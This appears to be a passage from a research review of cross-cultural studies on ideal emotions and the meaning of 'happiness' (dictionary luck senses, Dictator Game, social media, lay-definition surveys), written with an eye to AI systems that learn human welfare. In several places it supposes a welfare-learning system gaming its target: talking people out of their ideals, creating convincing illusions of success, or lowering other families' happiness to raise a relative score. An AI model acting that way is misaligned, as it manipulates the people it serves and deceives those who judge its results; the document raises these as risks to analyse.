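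In the most detailed of these studies, *Neurocultural evidence that ideal affect match promotes giving* (Park, Blevins and colleagues, 2017), 99 European American students at Stanford and 60 Korean students in Seoul played the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept. In each of 24 rounds, the student had $6 or $14 to divide and saw a computer-generated face that supposedly represented the recipient. Some faces had open, toothy "excited" smiles and others had closed "calm" ones. One round, drawn at random, counted for real money. Afterwards the students rated how trustworthy the recipients looked, from 1 to 7.

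| Students | Share offered to excited faces | Share offered to calm faces | Trust in excited faces | Trust in calm faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 66% | 41% | 6.28 | 4.49 |
| Korean | 30% | 37% | 3.38 | 4.36 |

The pattern held regardless of the face's race or sex. It appeared again with more realistic faces, among 32 European Americans and 55 Koreans. Park, Genevsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in small loans, where European Americans lent more to excited borrowers than Koreans did.

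The differences in the table are much larger than any in the questionnaires, and ideals explain only a little of them. In standardized units, culture's total effect on how much more money students gave to excited faces than to calm ones was 0.71. The path that Park and colleagues propose, from culture to ideals to trust to money, accounted for 0.04 of that, or about a twentieth. European Americans and Koreans clearly disagree about whether a broadly smiling stranger can be trusted, but most of that disagreement isn't explained by how they say they want to feel. The Korean students valued calm well above excitement, whereas in the pooled data South Koreans valued excitement almost as much as European Americans did, so this sample may not be typical.

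A second experiment by Park and colleagues better supports the idea that a person's own ideals matter. In it, 36 European American and Korean students played while in a brain scanner. Ideals differed between individuals but not between the two groups. Students who strongly preferred excitement to calm gave more to excited faces, and students with the opposite preference gave slightly more to calm faces. How excited or calm the students actually felt did not have this effect.

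Better information about the stranger weakens the effect. In *Cultural variation in the smiles we trust*, Cachia, Blevins and colleagues (2024) ran four studies in which 429 European Americans and 413 Taiwanese decided how much to invest in partners with known reputations. When half of a partner's previous players had called the partner trustworthy, an uninformative rating, both groups favoured the smile that fits their culture's ideal. When the figure was 80% or 20%, European Americans ignored the smile, while Taiwanese treated calm and unsmiling partners alike but still invested least in excited ones.

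That last result suggests that an apparent preference for calm may partly be a distrust of excitement. In the Dictator Game, too, Koreans and European Americans gave similar amounts to calm faces and differed mainly in how much they gave to excited ones. In an earlier brain-imaging study that Blevins and Tsai describe, European Americans showed about the same activity in a region associated with reward for calm and excited smiles, while Chinese students showed less for excited smiles. If an East Asian user avoided loud, beaming strangers, a system would have some evidence of what that user dislikes, but much less evidence that the user wants calm.

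Most of this work comes from Tsai's laboratory and its collaborators, and the samples are mainly students. Recruitment can also hide the cultural difference being studied. Blevins and Tsai report that in some early scanner studies, the Chinese students valued excitement as much as the European Americans did, apparently because the students who liked excitement most were the ones willing to lie in a scanner. An AI company would have the same problem if its first users in a country were the most adventurous people there.

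### Twitter and Weibo

Researchers can get far larger samples from social media, where people aren't answering a psychologist's questions. Cho, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China*, compared 2,191 American Twitter users with 2,191 users of the Chinese platform Weibo, matched for age and gender. They scored about 2.4 million tweets and 177,000 Weibo posts using a dictionary of more than 20,000 words, each rated for valence and arousal. A post's score on each measure is the average for its words, weighted by how often each word occurs.

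On both platforms arousal rises as posts become more pleasant or more unpleasant, which gives a V-shaped graph. With *V* for valence and *A* for arousal, both centred on zero, and *I* equal to 1 for pleasant posts and 0 for unpleasant ones, the best-fitting model was

*A* = β₀ + β₁|*V*| + β₂*I* + β₃*I*|*V*|

The slope of the unpleasant arm is β₁, and the slope of the pleasant arm is β₁ + β₃.

| Platform | Slope, unpleasant posts | Slope, pleasant posts |
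|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.573 | 0.573 − 0.392 = 0.181 |
| Weibo | 0.404 | 0.404 − 0.318 = 0.086 |

As posts become more pleasant, arousal rises about twice as fast on Twitter as on Weibo. This fits Tsai's account, and it comes from a different research group with a different method. But the Chinese dictionary is a translation of the English one, and each Chinese word is given the English word's scores, so the method can't detect a translation that is stronger or milder than the original. The posts are also old (2014 for Weibo, up to 2016 for Twitter), and the samples were collected differently, from paid survey participants on Twitter and from a crawl through networks of friends on Weibo.

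Twitter users were excited about birthdays, wins and weekends. Weibo users were excited too, but more often about celebrities and television, which complicates the idea of a calm culture. Cho and colleagues suggest that Chinese norms discourage excitement about one's own life but allow it about a celebrity's. If so, a system that inferred ideal emotions from posts about people's own lives would mistake modesty for a wish to be calm.

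### Whether people do better when they feel as they wish

Even if a system learned someone's emotional ideal correctly, helping them reach it would be worthwhile only if people are better off when they feel the way they want to feel. The 2006 studies suggest this is true, because they linked depression to the gap between actual and ideal emotion. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* cites later work that ties the gap to poorer psychological functioning.

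De Almeida and Uchida gave 54 Brazilian and 54 Japanese students the Affect Valuation Index and a scale that measures the risk of dropping out of work and society, as *hikikomori* in Japan do when they shut themselves in their rooms for six months or longer. The emotions students wanted to feel did not predict their risk in either country. In Brazil, students who felt more excitement were at lower risk (a coefficient of −0.40), and students with a larger gap between ideal and actual excitement were at higher risk (+0.40). In Japan, neither excitement nor calm was related to risk, although de Almeida and Uchida had expected calm to protect people there.

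The two Brazilian numbers probably reflect the same finding. The gap is ideal excitement minus actual excitement, so if ideals make no difference, a larger gap predicts risk only because actual excitement is lower. These students may have needed to feel more excited, whatever they wanted to feel. Any study that uses a gap score has this problem unless it also checks whether the gap predicts anything that actual feelings alone do not. The samples were small, though, and students at leading universities rarely drop out of society. The Brazilians also did not show the preference for excitement that Ruby and colleagues had found among Mexicans. They rated calm at 3.9 and excitement at 3.7, and the difference was not significant.

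Maya Tamir and her colleagues ran a much larger test in *The secret to happiness* (2017), with 2,324 people in eight countries. They asked whether happiness depends on having pleasant emotions or, as Aristotle thought, on having the emotions one wants to have. In every culture, happier people more often felt the emotions they wanted to feel, including unpleasant ones such as hatred. This was true even of people who wanted fewer pleasant emotions than they had, and after the researchers controlled for what people felt and wanted.

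This is the best evidence here that welfare depends on the match between the emotions people feel and those they want, and not just on pleasantness. If it holds up, a system that replaced a protester's anger with contentment could make the protester less happy. But Tamir and her colleagues measured feelings, wishes and happiness without changing any of them, so perhaps happy people come to want the emotions they already have.

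If the goal is to match feelings to ideals, someone whose ideal for calm is 4 and who feels calm at 3 can reach it by feeling calmer or by wanting less calm. The meditation class widened the gap, because it raised the ideal and left the feeling where it was. On a strict matching view, the class harmed the people who took it, though few meditators would agree. It might also be easier for a system rewarded for small gaps to talk people out of their ideals than to help people reach them.

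### Reading ideals from behaviour

The CD experiment shows how a system could infer the wrong ideals from choices. In the fitted model, preparing to direct added 1.28 to the log-odds of choosing the surfing CD, *Soundsplash*, and being European American instead of Hong Kong Chinese added 0.99. A Hong Kong student about to direct was therefore about as likely to choose it as a European American about to follow, since the difference of 0.29 is well within the margin of error. A system that saw only the choices would conclude that the two students have the same ideal. To avoid that mistake, it would also need to know whether each student was about to direct or follow.

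One remedy is to watch the same person in many situations. Tsai reports two studies that asked people repeatedly during the day how they felt and how they wanted to feel. Ideals varied less than moods, which suggests that a system would have something fairly stable to learn. But Chinese Americans' ideals varied more from moment to moment than European Americans'. A single figure for how much excitement a person wants would therefore describe a European American user better than a Chinese American one, even with equally good data on both.

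Ratings given after the fact introduce a different error. In a study of amusement park rides in Hong Kong, Tsai and her colleagues found that people's ideals were more closely related to how they expected to feel and how they remembered feeling than to how they felt on the ride. A system that learned from reviews would partly be learning what people think a good time should feel like. The reviews would help it estimate ideals, but would mislead it if it treated them as a record of enjoyment.

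The system's own behaviour also affects the evidence. An assistant that makes plans for its users to follow puts them in the follower's role. Judging by the card games, they will then want more calm and less excitement. The assistant could record a preference for calm that it had helped to produce, and offer still more calm. An assistant that takes orders might have the opposite effect. A system could at least estimate its own influence by varying who leads and checking whether the stated ideals change. Whether ideals that shift this easily deserve any authority is a question for the later arguments about welfare.

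## Dictionaries and historical texts: happiness as luck

The questionnaires and experiments asked people only about feelings, so they could not have detected the use of "happiness" to mean good fortune. The evidence for that meaning comes from word histories and dictionaries. In *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (2013), Oishi, Graham and colleagues found luck or good fortune in the dictionary definitions of happiness in 24 of 30 nations. This does not show that people in those nations think happiness and luck are the same thing, since one word can have both meanings.

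### Old words for happiness

The main ancient Greek word for happiness, *eudaimonia*, joins *eu* (good) to *daimon* (a god or spirit). In a 2004 essay in the journal Dædalus, the historian Darrin McMahon explains that the Greeks thought the gods worked through such spirits, so a person with a good one was lucky. The lawmaker Solon concluded that one should call no man happy until he is dead. On this view, nobody can measure a person's happiness while they are alive, because a later disaster could change how their whole life is judged.

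Many later words have similar origins. English "happy" comes from *hap*, meaning chance. German *Glück* and Norwegian *lykke* are related to English "luck", and French *bonheur* contains an old word for luck. McMahon overstates the pattern by claiming that the modern words for happiness are related to luck in every Indo-European language. Hindi *khushi*, for example, comes from a Persian word for "pleasant".

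The pattern extends beyond Europe. In the *Liji*, a Chinese classic compiled between the 5th and 1st centuries BC, *fu* meant being fortunate and free of obstacles. Persian *xoshbaxti* combines "pleasant" with *baxt*, or fate, and *baxt* traces back to Bhaga, a god who handed out fortune.

But a word's origin doesn't determine what people mean by it now. *Conceptualisations of xoshbaxti (‘happiness / prosperity’) and baxt (‘fate / luck’) in Persian* (2019) drew on dictionaries, blogs and a word-association task, and found that Persian speakers today connect *xoshbaxti* mainly with a good married life. In *От блаженството до кефа*, Micheva-Peycheva (2023) traces a different history for Bulgarian words for happiness, from bliss to pleasure. Most English speakers today have never heard of *hap*, so a system that relied on etymology would misunderstand what they mean by "happiness".

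### Whether Priam was happy

In Greek legend, Priam, the king of Troy, lost his rank, wealth, family and friends in war. Greek philosophers disagreed about whether a virtuous man could be happy after that. According to Oishi and colleagues, Plato's view implies that Priam's life was happy, because he was virtuous throughout, while Aristotle thought it was not, because Priam's luck had turned bad.

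For Aristotle, happiness was the activity of living and reasoning well over a complete life. Virtue mattered most, but a person also needed friends, health and resources, partly because it is hard to do fine things without them. Cicero later went further than Plato and argued that a good man could be happy even under torture, the kind of claim Aristotle had already dismissed as a philosopher's paradox.

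Plato and Aristotle both used the word for happiness to mean a life that goes well, but they disagreed about what such a life requires. Neither was concerned with how Priam felt, so a drug that lifted his mood would not have settled their dispute. The dispute adds virtue to the things that a system might take happiness to be, alongside excitement, calm and good fortune.

### Luck in thirty dictionaries

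To find out how common the fortune sense is today, Oishi and colleagues asked collaborators in each nation to choose the word or words closest to English "happiness". The collaborators then copied the definitions from the most authoritative dictionary they could find and translated them into English. Two research assistants scored each translation by where in the definition luck or good fortune appeared.

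| Score | Place of luck or good fortune |
|---|---|
| 3 | First definition |
| 2 | Second definition |
| 1 | Third definition or lower |
| 0 | Absent |

If a nation had several words, the researchers averaged the scores. The two assistants largely agreed (a correlation of 0.80). Only the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya scored zero. Oishi (2018), in *Culture and Subjective Well-Being*, lists Kenya among the nations with luck definitions and leaves out South Africa. This seems to be a slip, because the Swahili entry in the original study doesn't mention luck and the Afrikaans entry includes both fortune and fate.

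Oishi and colleagues conclude that happiness is "most frequently defined" as good luck and favourable conditions, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The average score was about 1.55, so luck typically ranked below the second definition. Every nation's entries also include some kind of pleasure, joy or satisfaction, so most of these dictionaries define happiness as both luck and a feeling.

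The assistants also counted favourable life circumstances as luck. The Chinese definitions mention circumstances that put people at ease, and the Romanian ones mention something "good, favorable", but neither set refers to luck or fortune. Without China and Romania, the count would be 22. Ecuador scored zero, although its entry includes freedom from inconvenience and trouble, which is close to the old meaning of *fu*.

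Translation also made a difference. The collaborators for China and Singapore used dictionaries with the same title, possibly in different editions. The translation from China defines *kuaile* with "excited" and "relaxing", while the one from Singapore has "feeling fortunate or satisfied". A coder who read only English would find luck only in the translation from Singapore.

The results also depended on which words the collaborators chose. Brazil's first collaborator chose *alegria* and *alegre*, which are closer to "joy" and "joyful", and their definitions don't mention luck. Brazil has a luck definition only because later collaborators proposed *felicidade*. This was the only disagreement among the 17 nations where the researchers asked for a second opinion, which is reassuring. But Iran was not one of the 17, and its collaborator submitted *khoshhali* rather than *xoshbaxti*, which contains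 the word for fate. Some of the sources were also weak. The Punjabi dictionary dates from 1895, and the Hindi and Persian definitions came from websites.

Oishi and colleagues point out that nations with the same language can define happiness differently. Australian dictionaries give "good fortune" as a meaning, while American ones have dropped it. Guatemala's Spanish entry includes luck, but those of Spain, Argentina and Ecuador do not. They take this as a sign that definitions reflect local history and culture. The Australian example may support this view, because the Macquarie is an Australian dictionary, but the Spanish examples don't. Ecuador's definition, like Spain's, comes from the Royal Spanish Academy in Madrid, and Guatemala's comes from the publisher Larousse, so the difference could easily be between publishers.

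The researchers then tested whether five features of a nation went with a higher luck score.

| Feature of the nation | Correlation with luck score | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the equator | 0.362 | .049 |
| Income per head | 0.126 | .509 |
| Individualism | 0.124 | .555 |
| Foreign-born immigrants | −0.073 | .702 |
| Historical prevalence of disease | −0.287 | .125 |

Of the five variables, only distance from the equator reached significance, and it barely did. If none of the five were really related to luck definitions, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would still be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The data give little support to Oishi and colleagues' suggestion that luck mattered more where a harsh climate made food and shelter hard to get. They had also expected collectivist nations to be more likely to define happiness as luck, but found no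 sign of this. The 30 nations have only 22 languages between them, so they are not 30 independent cases.

### How American English lost the fortune sense

Oishi and colleagues also traced the word over time in the United States, starting with the editions of Webster's unabridged dictionary in one university library.

| Editions | Feeling sense | Fortune sense |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 to 1888 | First | Second |
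| 1894 to 1910 | Second | First |
| 1936 (two versions) | First in one, second in the other | Second in one, first in the other |
| 1961 | Second | First, but marked "archaic" |

The luck sense did not decline steadily, since the feeling sense already came first in 1850 and luck moved ahead of it in 1894. The 1961 edition also shows a problem with scoring definitions by their order, because its first definition is the one Americans had stopped using. A dictionary that lists the oldest meaning first would get a high luck score even if nobody still used the word that way.

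Presidential speeches are better evidence of usage. Two coders read every sentence containing "happy" or "happiness" in the State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2010 and judged whether it referred to luck or good fortune. In 1812 James Madison wrote of "the happy condition of our country", meaning high wages and easily earned livelihoods. In 2003 George W. Bush spoke of seniors "happy with the current Medicare system". The fortune sense became less common over time (a correlation of −0.37 with the year) and dropped sharply after Woodrow Wilson, around 1920.

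However, presidents also used the words less overall (−0.47). George Washington used them 2.25 times per address and George W. Bush 0.38 times. Some of the decline in the fortune sense must come from this overall decline. The clearest test would be whether the share of uses that meant good fortune fell, but Oishi and colleagues report only the number of such uses, adjusted for speech length. Judging by their averages, about seven in ten uses over the whole period had the fortune sense.

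In American books, "happy nation" appeared 2.82 times as often as "happy person" before 1920. After 1920, "happy person" was more than five times as common. This fits the change in the speeches, but "happy person" can still mean a lucky person, so the phrases mainly show a shift from talking about the public to talking about individuals.

Oishi and colleagues think that Americans stopped seeing happiness as luck when growing wealth gave them more control over their lives. Income per head rose steadily over the two centuries (its correlation with the calendar year is 0.99), so these data can't separate the effect of wealth from that of anything else that changed in the same period. The old sense hasn't vanished completely, since Americans still call a lucky coincidence a happy one.

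### Three ways luck and happiness can be related

A learner that keeps finding luck mentioned in definitions of happiness could interpret this in three ways. The word "happiness" might have two senses, as "bank" does. Luck might be a cause of happiness. Or luck might be part of what happiness is, so that nobody could be happy without it.

The Norwegian entry for *lykke* shows how hard it is to tell these apart. In slightly shortened form, its definitions are:

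1. Destiny or coincidence.
2. Fortunate destiny or luck, including things turning out well and wishes of good luck.
3. Good living conditions.
4. A deep and lasting feeling of enjoyment and well-being.

Suppose Kari wins the lottery and feels miserable, while Ola is deeply content despite years of bad luck. Whether each of them has *lykke* depends on how luck and happiness are related.

| Relation | Kari, lucky but wretched | Ola, unlucky but contented |
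|---|---|---|
| Two senses of one word | Yes in the second sense, no in the fourth | No in the second sense, yes in the fourth |
| Luck causes happiness | No, because the usual effect didn't follow | Yes, by some other route |
| Luck is part of happiness | No, because the feeling is missing | No, because the luck is missing |

The numbered list fits best with *lykke* having two senses. But lexicographers number meanings to help readers find them, and the entry doesn't show whether Norwegians would deny that Ola has *lykke*. The Estonian entry for *õnnelik* more explicitly makes luck a cause of gladness, describing a person who is lucky "and therefore has a reason to be glad".

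The most carefully argued case of luck as part of happiness is French *bonheur*. In *What's wrong with «Happiness Studies»?* (2011), Wierzbicka breaks words down into about 65 simple concepts, such as GOOD, WANT and HAPPEN, that she believes every language can express. In her analysis, one meaning of *bonheur* requires that something very good and rare has really happened to the person. English "happiness" requires only that the person can think good things are happening. So a man who is delighted because a clerical error made him think he was promoted has happiness, but not *bonheur* in this sense. Wierzbicka bases this on dictionary examples and passages from a novel. Her analysis would be more convincing if someone had asked French speakers about such cases.

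A welfare-learning system would have to treat each possibility differently. If the word has two senses, the system should sort the sentences it learns from and learn two concepts. If luck is only a cause of happiness, the system could replace good fortune with anything that produced the same feeling. If luck is part of happiness, that replacement would take away some of what people wanted. Mistaking a part for a cause is therefore the most dangerous error, because the system could then give people convincing illusions of success and record them as happy.

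Ordinary speech gives some evidence of two senses, happiness and luck. DW's *German idioms about happiness, joy and luck* (2021) explains that *Glück* can mean either. Grammar usually shows which is meant. *Glück haben* (to have *Glück*) is to be lucky, and *glücklich sein* is to be happy. In Czech, too, having *štěstí* means being lucky. But Radio Prague International's *The road to happiness* discusses a song lyric in which the person who loves could be either happy or lucky.

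Lasnik and Chiang (2023) studied metaphors in 8,000 examples from English, German, Greek and Slovene in *When happiness can be luck*. Across the languages, people spoke of happiness as something within a person that they could pursue, and of luck as something outside that they could not. This suggests that speakers keep the two apart even when they use one word for both. In German and Slovene, though, the researchers had to decide which examples were about luck, and the metaphors may have influenced their decisions.

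Other evidence suggests that the two meanings affect each other. Oishi describes a belief among Koreans that each person has a fixed amount of happiness, much like a fixed amount of luck, so a happy day today leaves less happiness for tomorrow. This belief would be strange if luck and happiness merely shared a word.

When one word expresses two meanings, linguists call it colexification. *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (2025) reports that closely related concepts are more likely to share a word, although some shared words are accidents. To reduce these accidents, the study looks for pairs of meanings that share a word in several languages of a family. Happiness and luck share a word in many unrelated languages, including Estonian, Korean, Turkish and German, so accident is an unlikely explanation. But languages can copy such pairings from their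 neighbours, and Estonian could have taken this one from German. A shared word also doesn't show how its meanings are related, since they could be, for example, a cause and its effect or a whole and its part.

A system also cannot assume that neighbouring languages work alike. *Patterns of Persistence and Diffusibility across the World's Languages* (2024) cites earlier research showing that languages connect emotion concepts differently. The linguist Lucie Saicová Římalová compared how similarly words are used in large collections of Polish, Czech and Slovak text. She found that the importance of luck to the idea of happiness differed in each language, though the three are closely related. She acknowledges that the method needs careful human interpretation. When a word can mean either happiness or luck, its similarity to "luck" may come entirely from sentences in which it means luck.

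### How freely people say "happy"

English "happy" differs from its usual translations in strength as well as in its connection with luck. In her Dædalus essay, Wierzbicka argues that the French, German, Polish and Russian words refer to exceptional states, while English speakers call themselves happy about almost anything. An English speaker will be "quite happy" to do a small favour. A French dictionary translates "quite happy" here as *volontiers* (gladly) rather than *heureux*, the standard word for "happy". In the text collections Wierzbicka cites, "happy" is about two and a half times as common as *heureux*.

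Wierzbicka exaggerates when she further claims that the French, Italian and Russian words don't come in degrees, so that nobody could ask in those languages how happy people are. *Très heureux* (very happy) is ordinary French, and European surveys have long asked people whether they are very, fairly or not too happy. Her weaker claim, that the threshold for using the word is higher, is enough to cause problems for a welfare-learning system.

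Suppose Emma in Chicago and Claire in Lyon feel equally good on the same four days, at 5, 7, 7 and 9 out of 10. Emma says "happy" for anything above 6, and Claire says *heureuse* only above 8. Emma reports three happy days and Claire reports one. A system that counted these words would rank Claire as needing more help.

This may explain why, in the dictionary study, nations with higher luck scores reported less happiness in Gallup's 2008 world poll (*r* = −.405, *p* = .029, 29 nations). Oishi and colleagues had predicted this result because they expected people who think of happiness as rare good luck to say they are happy less often.

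The correlation has other possible explanations. Hard lives could make people both less happy and more inclined to connect happiness with luck. Three of the six nations without luck definitions are Spanish-speaking, so habits of expression in those countries could account for much of the result. Norms about cheerfulness also differ. Wierzbicka quotes a Pole who had learned that when Americans say something was great, they mean it was good, and when they say it was okay, they mean it was bad.

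The economist Richard Layard found that Chinese students reported almost the same average happiness whether they answered in Chinese or in English, which is evidence against an effect of wording, at least in Chinese. Layard took this as reassurance that the words mean the same thing, but Wierzbicka points out that the averages could match even if the meanings differ. The students may also have given the English word the meaning of the Chinese one.

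Oishi and colleagues suggest asking people how lucky they feel and statistically removing that from their happiness scores. The correction makes sense if luck is only a second meaning of the word for happiness that contaminates the answers. If luck causes happiness or is part of it, the correction would remove some of what the survey is meant to measure.

### From excitement to peacefulness

The feeling sense of happiness also varies. Webster's 1961 definition ranges from "mere contentment to deep and intense joy in living", which includes both the calm and the excited ideals. In *The Shifting Meaning of Happiness*, Mogilner, Kamvar and Aaker (2011) found that which part of this range Americans mean by the word depends on their age.

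Researchers collected 12 million sentences containing "I feel" or "I am feeling" from personal blogs. Of the sentences by writers whose ages were known, 1,833 combined "happy" with either an excited word, such as "giddy", or a peaceful one, such as "relaxed".

| Age | Excited to peaceful, in sentences with "happy" | Number of sentences | Excited to peaceful, in all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 1.85 to 1 | 636 | 1.49 to 1 |
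| 20s | 1.48 to 1 | 998 | 1.45 to 1 |
| 30s | 1 to 1.19 | 149 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 40s | 1 to 3.42 | 31 | 1 to 1.40 |
| 50s | 1 to 8.00 | 18 | 1 to 1.66 |

Older bloggers wrote more about peaceful feelings in general, but the shift was much larger in sentences that also contained "happy". The most extreme ratio is the least reliable, because it comes from 16 peaceful sentences and 2 excited ones.

An experiment by Mogilner and colleagues supports the pattern. They played 74 people an exciting and a peaceful version of the same song, in random order, and asked how happy they felt during each. People aged 18 to 25 felt happier during the exciting version (2.77 against 2.36 on a five-point scale), while people over 50 felt happier during the peaceful one (3.03 against 2.20).

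These differences could be generational, since today's older people may always have preferred peace. Mogilner and colleagues think instead that people focus more on the present as they age and have less future ahead of them. To test this, they had some participants listen to a five-minute recording of instructions to close their eyes and attend to the present moment. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they defined happiness as feeling excited and as feeling peaceful.

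| Group | Happiness as excitement | Happiness as peacefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, no recording | 5.92 | 5.12 |
| Under 25, after the recording | 4.75 | 5.90 |
| Over 50, no recording | 4.59 | 6.41 |
| Over 50, after the recording | 4.62 | 6.23 |

Mogilner and colleagues regard this as evidence against a difference between generations. The result shows that young people's definitions can move towards those of older people, but not that today's older people changed theirs in this way. The recording was much like a meditation, and the comparison group listened to nothing, so the young listeners may have answered as they did only because they felt relaxed and were thinking about peace.

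The pooled questionnaire data described earlier partly agree with this. Older people in all three cultural groups wanted less excitement, but they did not want more calm. Perhaps calm makes up more of what older people call happiness mainly because excitement makes up less.

In every group, both ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so people could accept both meanings. But if a system asked a 20-year-old what happiness is, the answer would depend on whether the system had just played a relaxation exercise. A system that learned the word from blogs would also learn it mostly from the young, since people in their teens and twenties wrote nearly nine in ten of the "happy" sentences in the study.

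## Surveys on what happiness means and how much of it people want

Dictionaries list senses of "happiness" that few people would mention if asked what happiness is. When researchers asked this of 2,799 adults in 12 countries, only 13 of the 7,551 answers (0.17%) were about luck.

*Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues, 2016) surveyed city dwellers aged 30 to 60 in Europe, the Americas, India, South Africa and New Zealand, but none in East Asia. It asked them "What is happiness for you?" and had them answer in their own words and language. Coders split each reply into as many as six ideas and sorted them into categories. "Peace of mind, and my children being healthy" would count as two ideas, one about a state of mind and one about family.

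Almost 58% of the answers were about the circumstances of a person's life, mainly family and other relationships. The rest described a state of mind. The largest group of these, at almost 30%, described what Delle Fave and colleagues call inner harmony, which includes inner peace, balance and contentment. It was the most common psychological definition in every country except Croatia.

That makes harmony sound more dominant than it was. When the figures for each country are added up, about 28% of participants mentioned it at all, compared with roughly 32% for family and 29% for other relationships. The category was also broad, since the coders put serenity under harmony, along with accepting one's life and balancing one's wishes against one's achievements. They put joy and enthusiasm under "positive emotions", so the leading category included calm states but mostly excluded excited ones.

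Harmony, which psychologists usually associate with East Asia, is common in this sample even though it includes no East Asians. Among people who gave a psychological definition, 57% of Hungarians and 42% of Americans mentioned harmony, compared with 26% of Mexicans. This fits the pooled questionnaire ratings, in which European Americans also wanted calm more than excitement.

### What happened to luck

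Luck is nearly absent from the answers, even though most of these countries' dictionaries mention luck or fortune under "happiness". Part of the reason is that the question "What is happiness for you?" prompts people to describe a good life rather than list the uses of a word. A Norwegian can wish a friend *lykke* before an exam and still not think of luck when asked what *lykke* is.

The two studies also counted differently. In the dictionary study, the research assistants treated favourable circumstances as a form of luck. Delle Fave and colleagues had separate categories for health, work and standard of living, so some of what the dictionary study called good fortune appears in theirs under other names. Good circumstances therefore remain in these definitions, although chance has almost disappeared. A welfare-learning system that discarded the fortune sense altogether because of the 0.17%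 figure would lose much of what people said.

A welfare-learning system would still have to work out what respondents meant. Delle Fave and colleagues chose their wording to avoid the question "What makes you happy?", but a father who answers "my children" could be naming a cause of his happiness or a part of it.

They suggest that language explains some of the differences between countries. Norwegians talked a great deal about circumstances, perhaps because *lykke* can mean good living conditions. But the word can't explain why 85% of New Zealanders gave at least one psychological definition compared with 54% of Americans, since both groups were asked about the same English word.

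### Happiness with drawbacks

Nearly everything in those definitions is positive. In a 2009 study by Yukiko Uchida and Shinobu Kitayama, Japanese students also described a bad side of happiness. According to *Personal or Interpersonal Construal of Happiness* (Uchida and Ogihara, 2012), American and Japanese students in that study listed up to five features, effects or consequences of happiness and rated how desirable each was. The Americans rated 98% of their descriptions as positive, and the Japanese 67%.

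Other students then sorted the descriptions into piles by similarity. In both countries the piles included pleasant feelings, personal achievement and getting along with others. The Japanese descriptions formed two more piles. One was about social disruption, such as other people's envy or a happy person's failure to pay attention to those around them. The other contained more detached views, for example that happiness doesn't last or that it lets people avoid reality.

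*The folk psychology of happiness in Korea* (Choi, Kim and Uchida, 2016) repeated the study with 70 students in Seoul, who rated 78% of their descriptions as positive. Some wrote that happiness makes people greedy or makes it hard to concentrate. All three samples were small (the original study had 95 Americans and 73 Japanese). A description counted as positive only if its writer rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, so the rest include lukewarm ones. The students could also list consequences of happiness, and someone who writes that it causes envy may still think the feeling itself is entirely good. But the Americans could list consequences too, and they rarely listed harmful ones.

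Some people are wary of being happy at all. Earlier research, described in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024), found four beliefs behind this aversion: that happiness makes misfortune more likely, that pursuing it makes someone a worse person, that being happy is bad for the happy person and for others, and that pursuing happiness harms other people. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

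All four are beliefs about what happiness leads to, so they could be true or false. A system that treated the fear as a simple preference for less happiness might withhold something that people would welcome if they thought it was safe. But if it dismissed the fear as superstition, it might ignore a real risk, since people do envy their happy neighbours.

### How happy the ideal person is

Krys and colleagues asked 12,819 people in 49 countries how much happiness they regard as ideal. They used the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a standard set of five statements such as "So far you have gotten the important things you want in life". People first rated how well each statement described themselves, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (exactly), and then how far "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with it.

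The average ideal was 7.45 in the countries of Northwestern Europe and 6.51 in the other countries. Krys and colleagues interpret a 7 as "very happy". In Germany, 86% of participants put the ideal at 7 or higher. In Bhutan, 81.5% put it below 7, as did at least 70% in Japan, Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan. Richer, more democratic and more individualistic countries tended to have higher ideals, even after the researchers controlled for how satisfied people actually were. An older dataset covering 41 countries shows much the same pattern. Krys and colleagues suggest that the mild climate the Gulf Stream gives Northwestern Europe left people there freer to pursue happiness, but correlations between countries can't establish that.

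The effect size of 1.93 for the gap between Northwestern Europe and the other countries can't be compared with the 0.32 for ideal excitement in the questionnaire studies. Krys and colleagues divided the gap by the spread of country averages, which is much smaller than the spread among individuals and so gives a larger effect size.

Their conclusion that maximizing happiness isn't a universal aim is well supported, and their figures suggest that maximizing is unusual everywhere. Only about 15% of all participants chose the maximum, and even the Northwestern European average, though higher than most, is more than a point and a half below it. Still, 97% thought it ideal to be at least a little happy, and more than 70% set the ideal above their own level. A system that raised people's satisfaction would therefore at first be doing what most of them seem to want, but if it never stopped, it would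 overshoot the stated ideal of about 85% of them.

These ratings may be weaker evidence of how much happiness people want for themselves than they appear to be. Participants described a perfect person, and in a culture that values constant self-improvement, a perfect person might never be fully satisfied. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what people would like to be from what they think they ought to be. The scale also measures satisfaction rather than pleasant feelings, and Uchida and Ogihara argue that its emphasis on personal achievement suits Americans better than Japanese. Still, a more direct question gives a similar result. Uchida (2012) reports that many Japanese people consider a happiness of about 7 out of 10 ideal.

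### Happy families

A person might also want only moderate satisfaction for herself because she cares more about how her family is doing. The Happiness Meanders project, which supplied the 49-country data, asked about this too. Krys, Teyssier and colleagues (2026), in *Happiness Meanders*, released the answers of 12,361 people in 48 countries, whom they surveyed between 2017 and 2019. The questions combine two distinctions, with statements along these lines:

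| Whose happiness | Life satisfaction | Interdependent happiness |
|---|---|---|
| The individual's | Your life is in excellent condition | You are as happy as the people around you |
| The family's | Your family's life is in excellent condition | Your family is as happy as the families around it |

Interdependent happiness is a concept from Japanese research. Its nine-statement measure covers harmony with others, making loved ones happy, feeling calm, and being much like everyone else. Participants responded to each statement twice, once about their actual lives and once for the ideal person.

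The interdependent scale corrects a bias towards personal achievement, but it would be a dangerous target for a system to optimise. A family in a ruined village could truthfully say that it is as happy as its neighbours. A system rewarded for agreement with that statement could increase its reward by making happier families less happy.

The dataset could show whether people who want moderate satisfaction for themselves want more for their families, but Krys and colleagues note that nobody has yet systematically examined its data on the gap between actual and ideal happiness. It can't show whether those people also prefer calm to excitement, because the questionnaire measures how often people feel and express 30 emotions, not how often they would like to. The national averages are rough because they come from convenience samples of about 200 people per country, recruited through academic networks.

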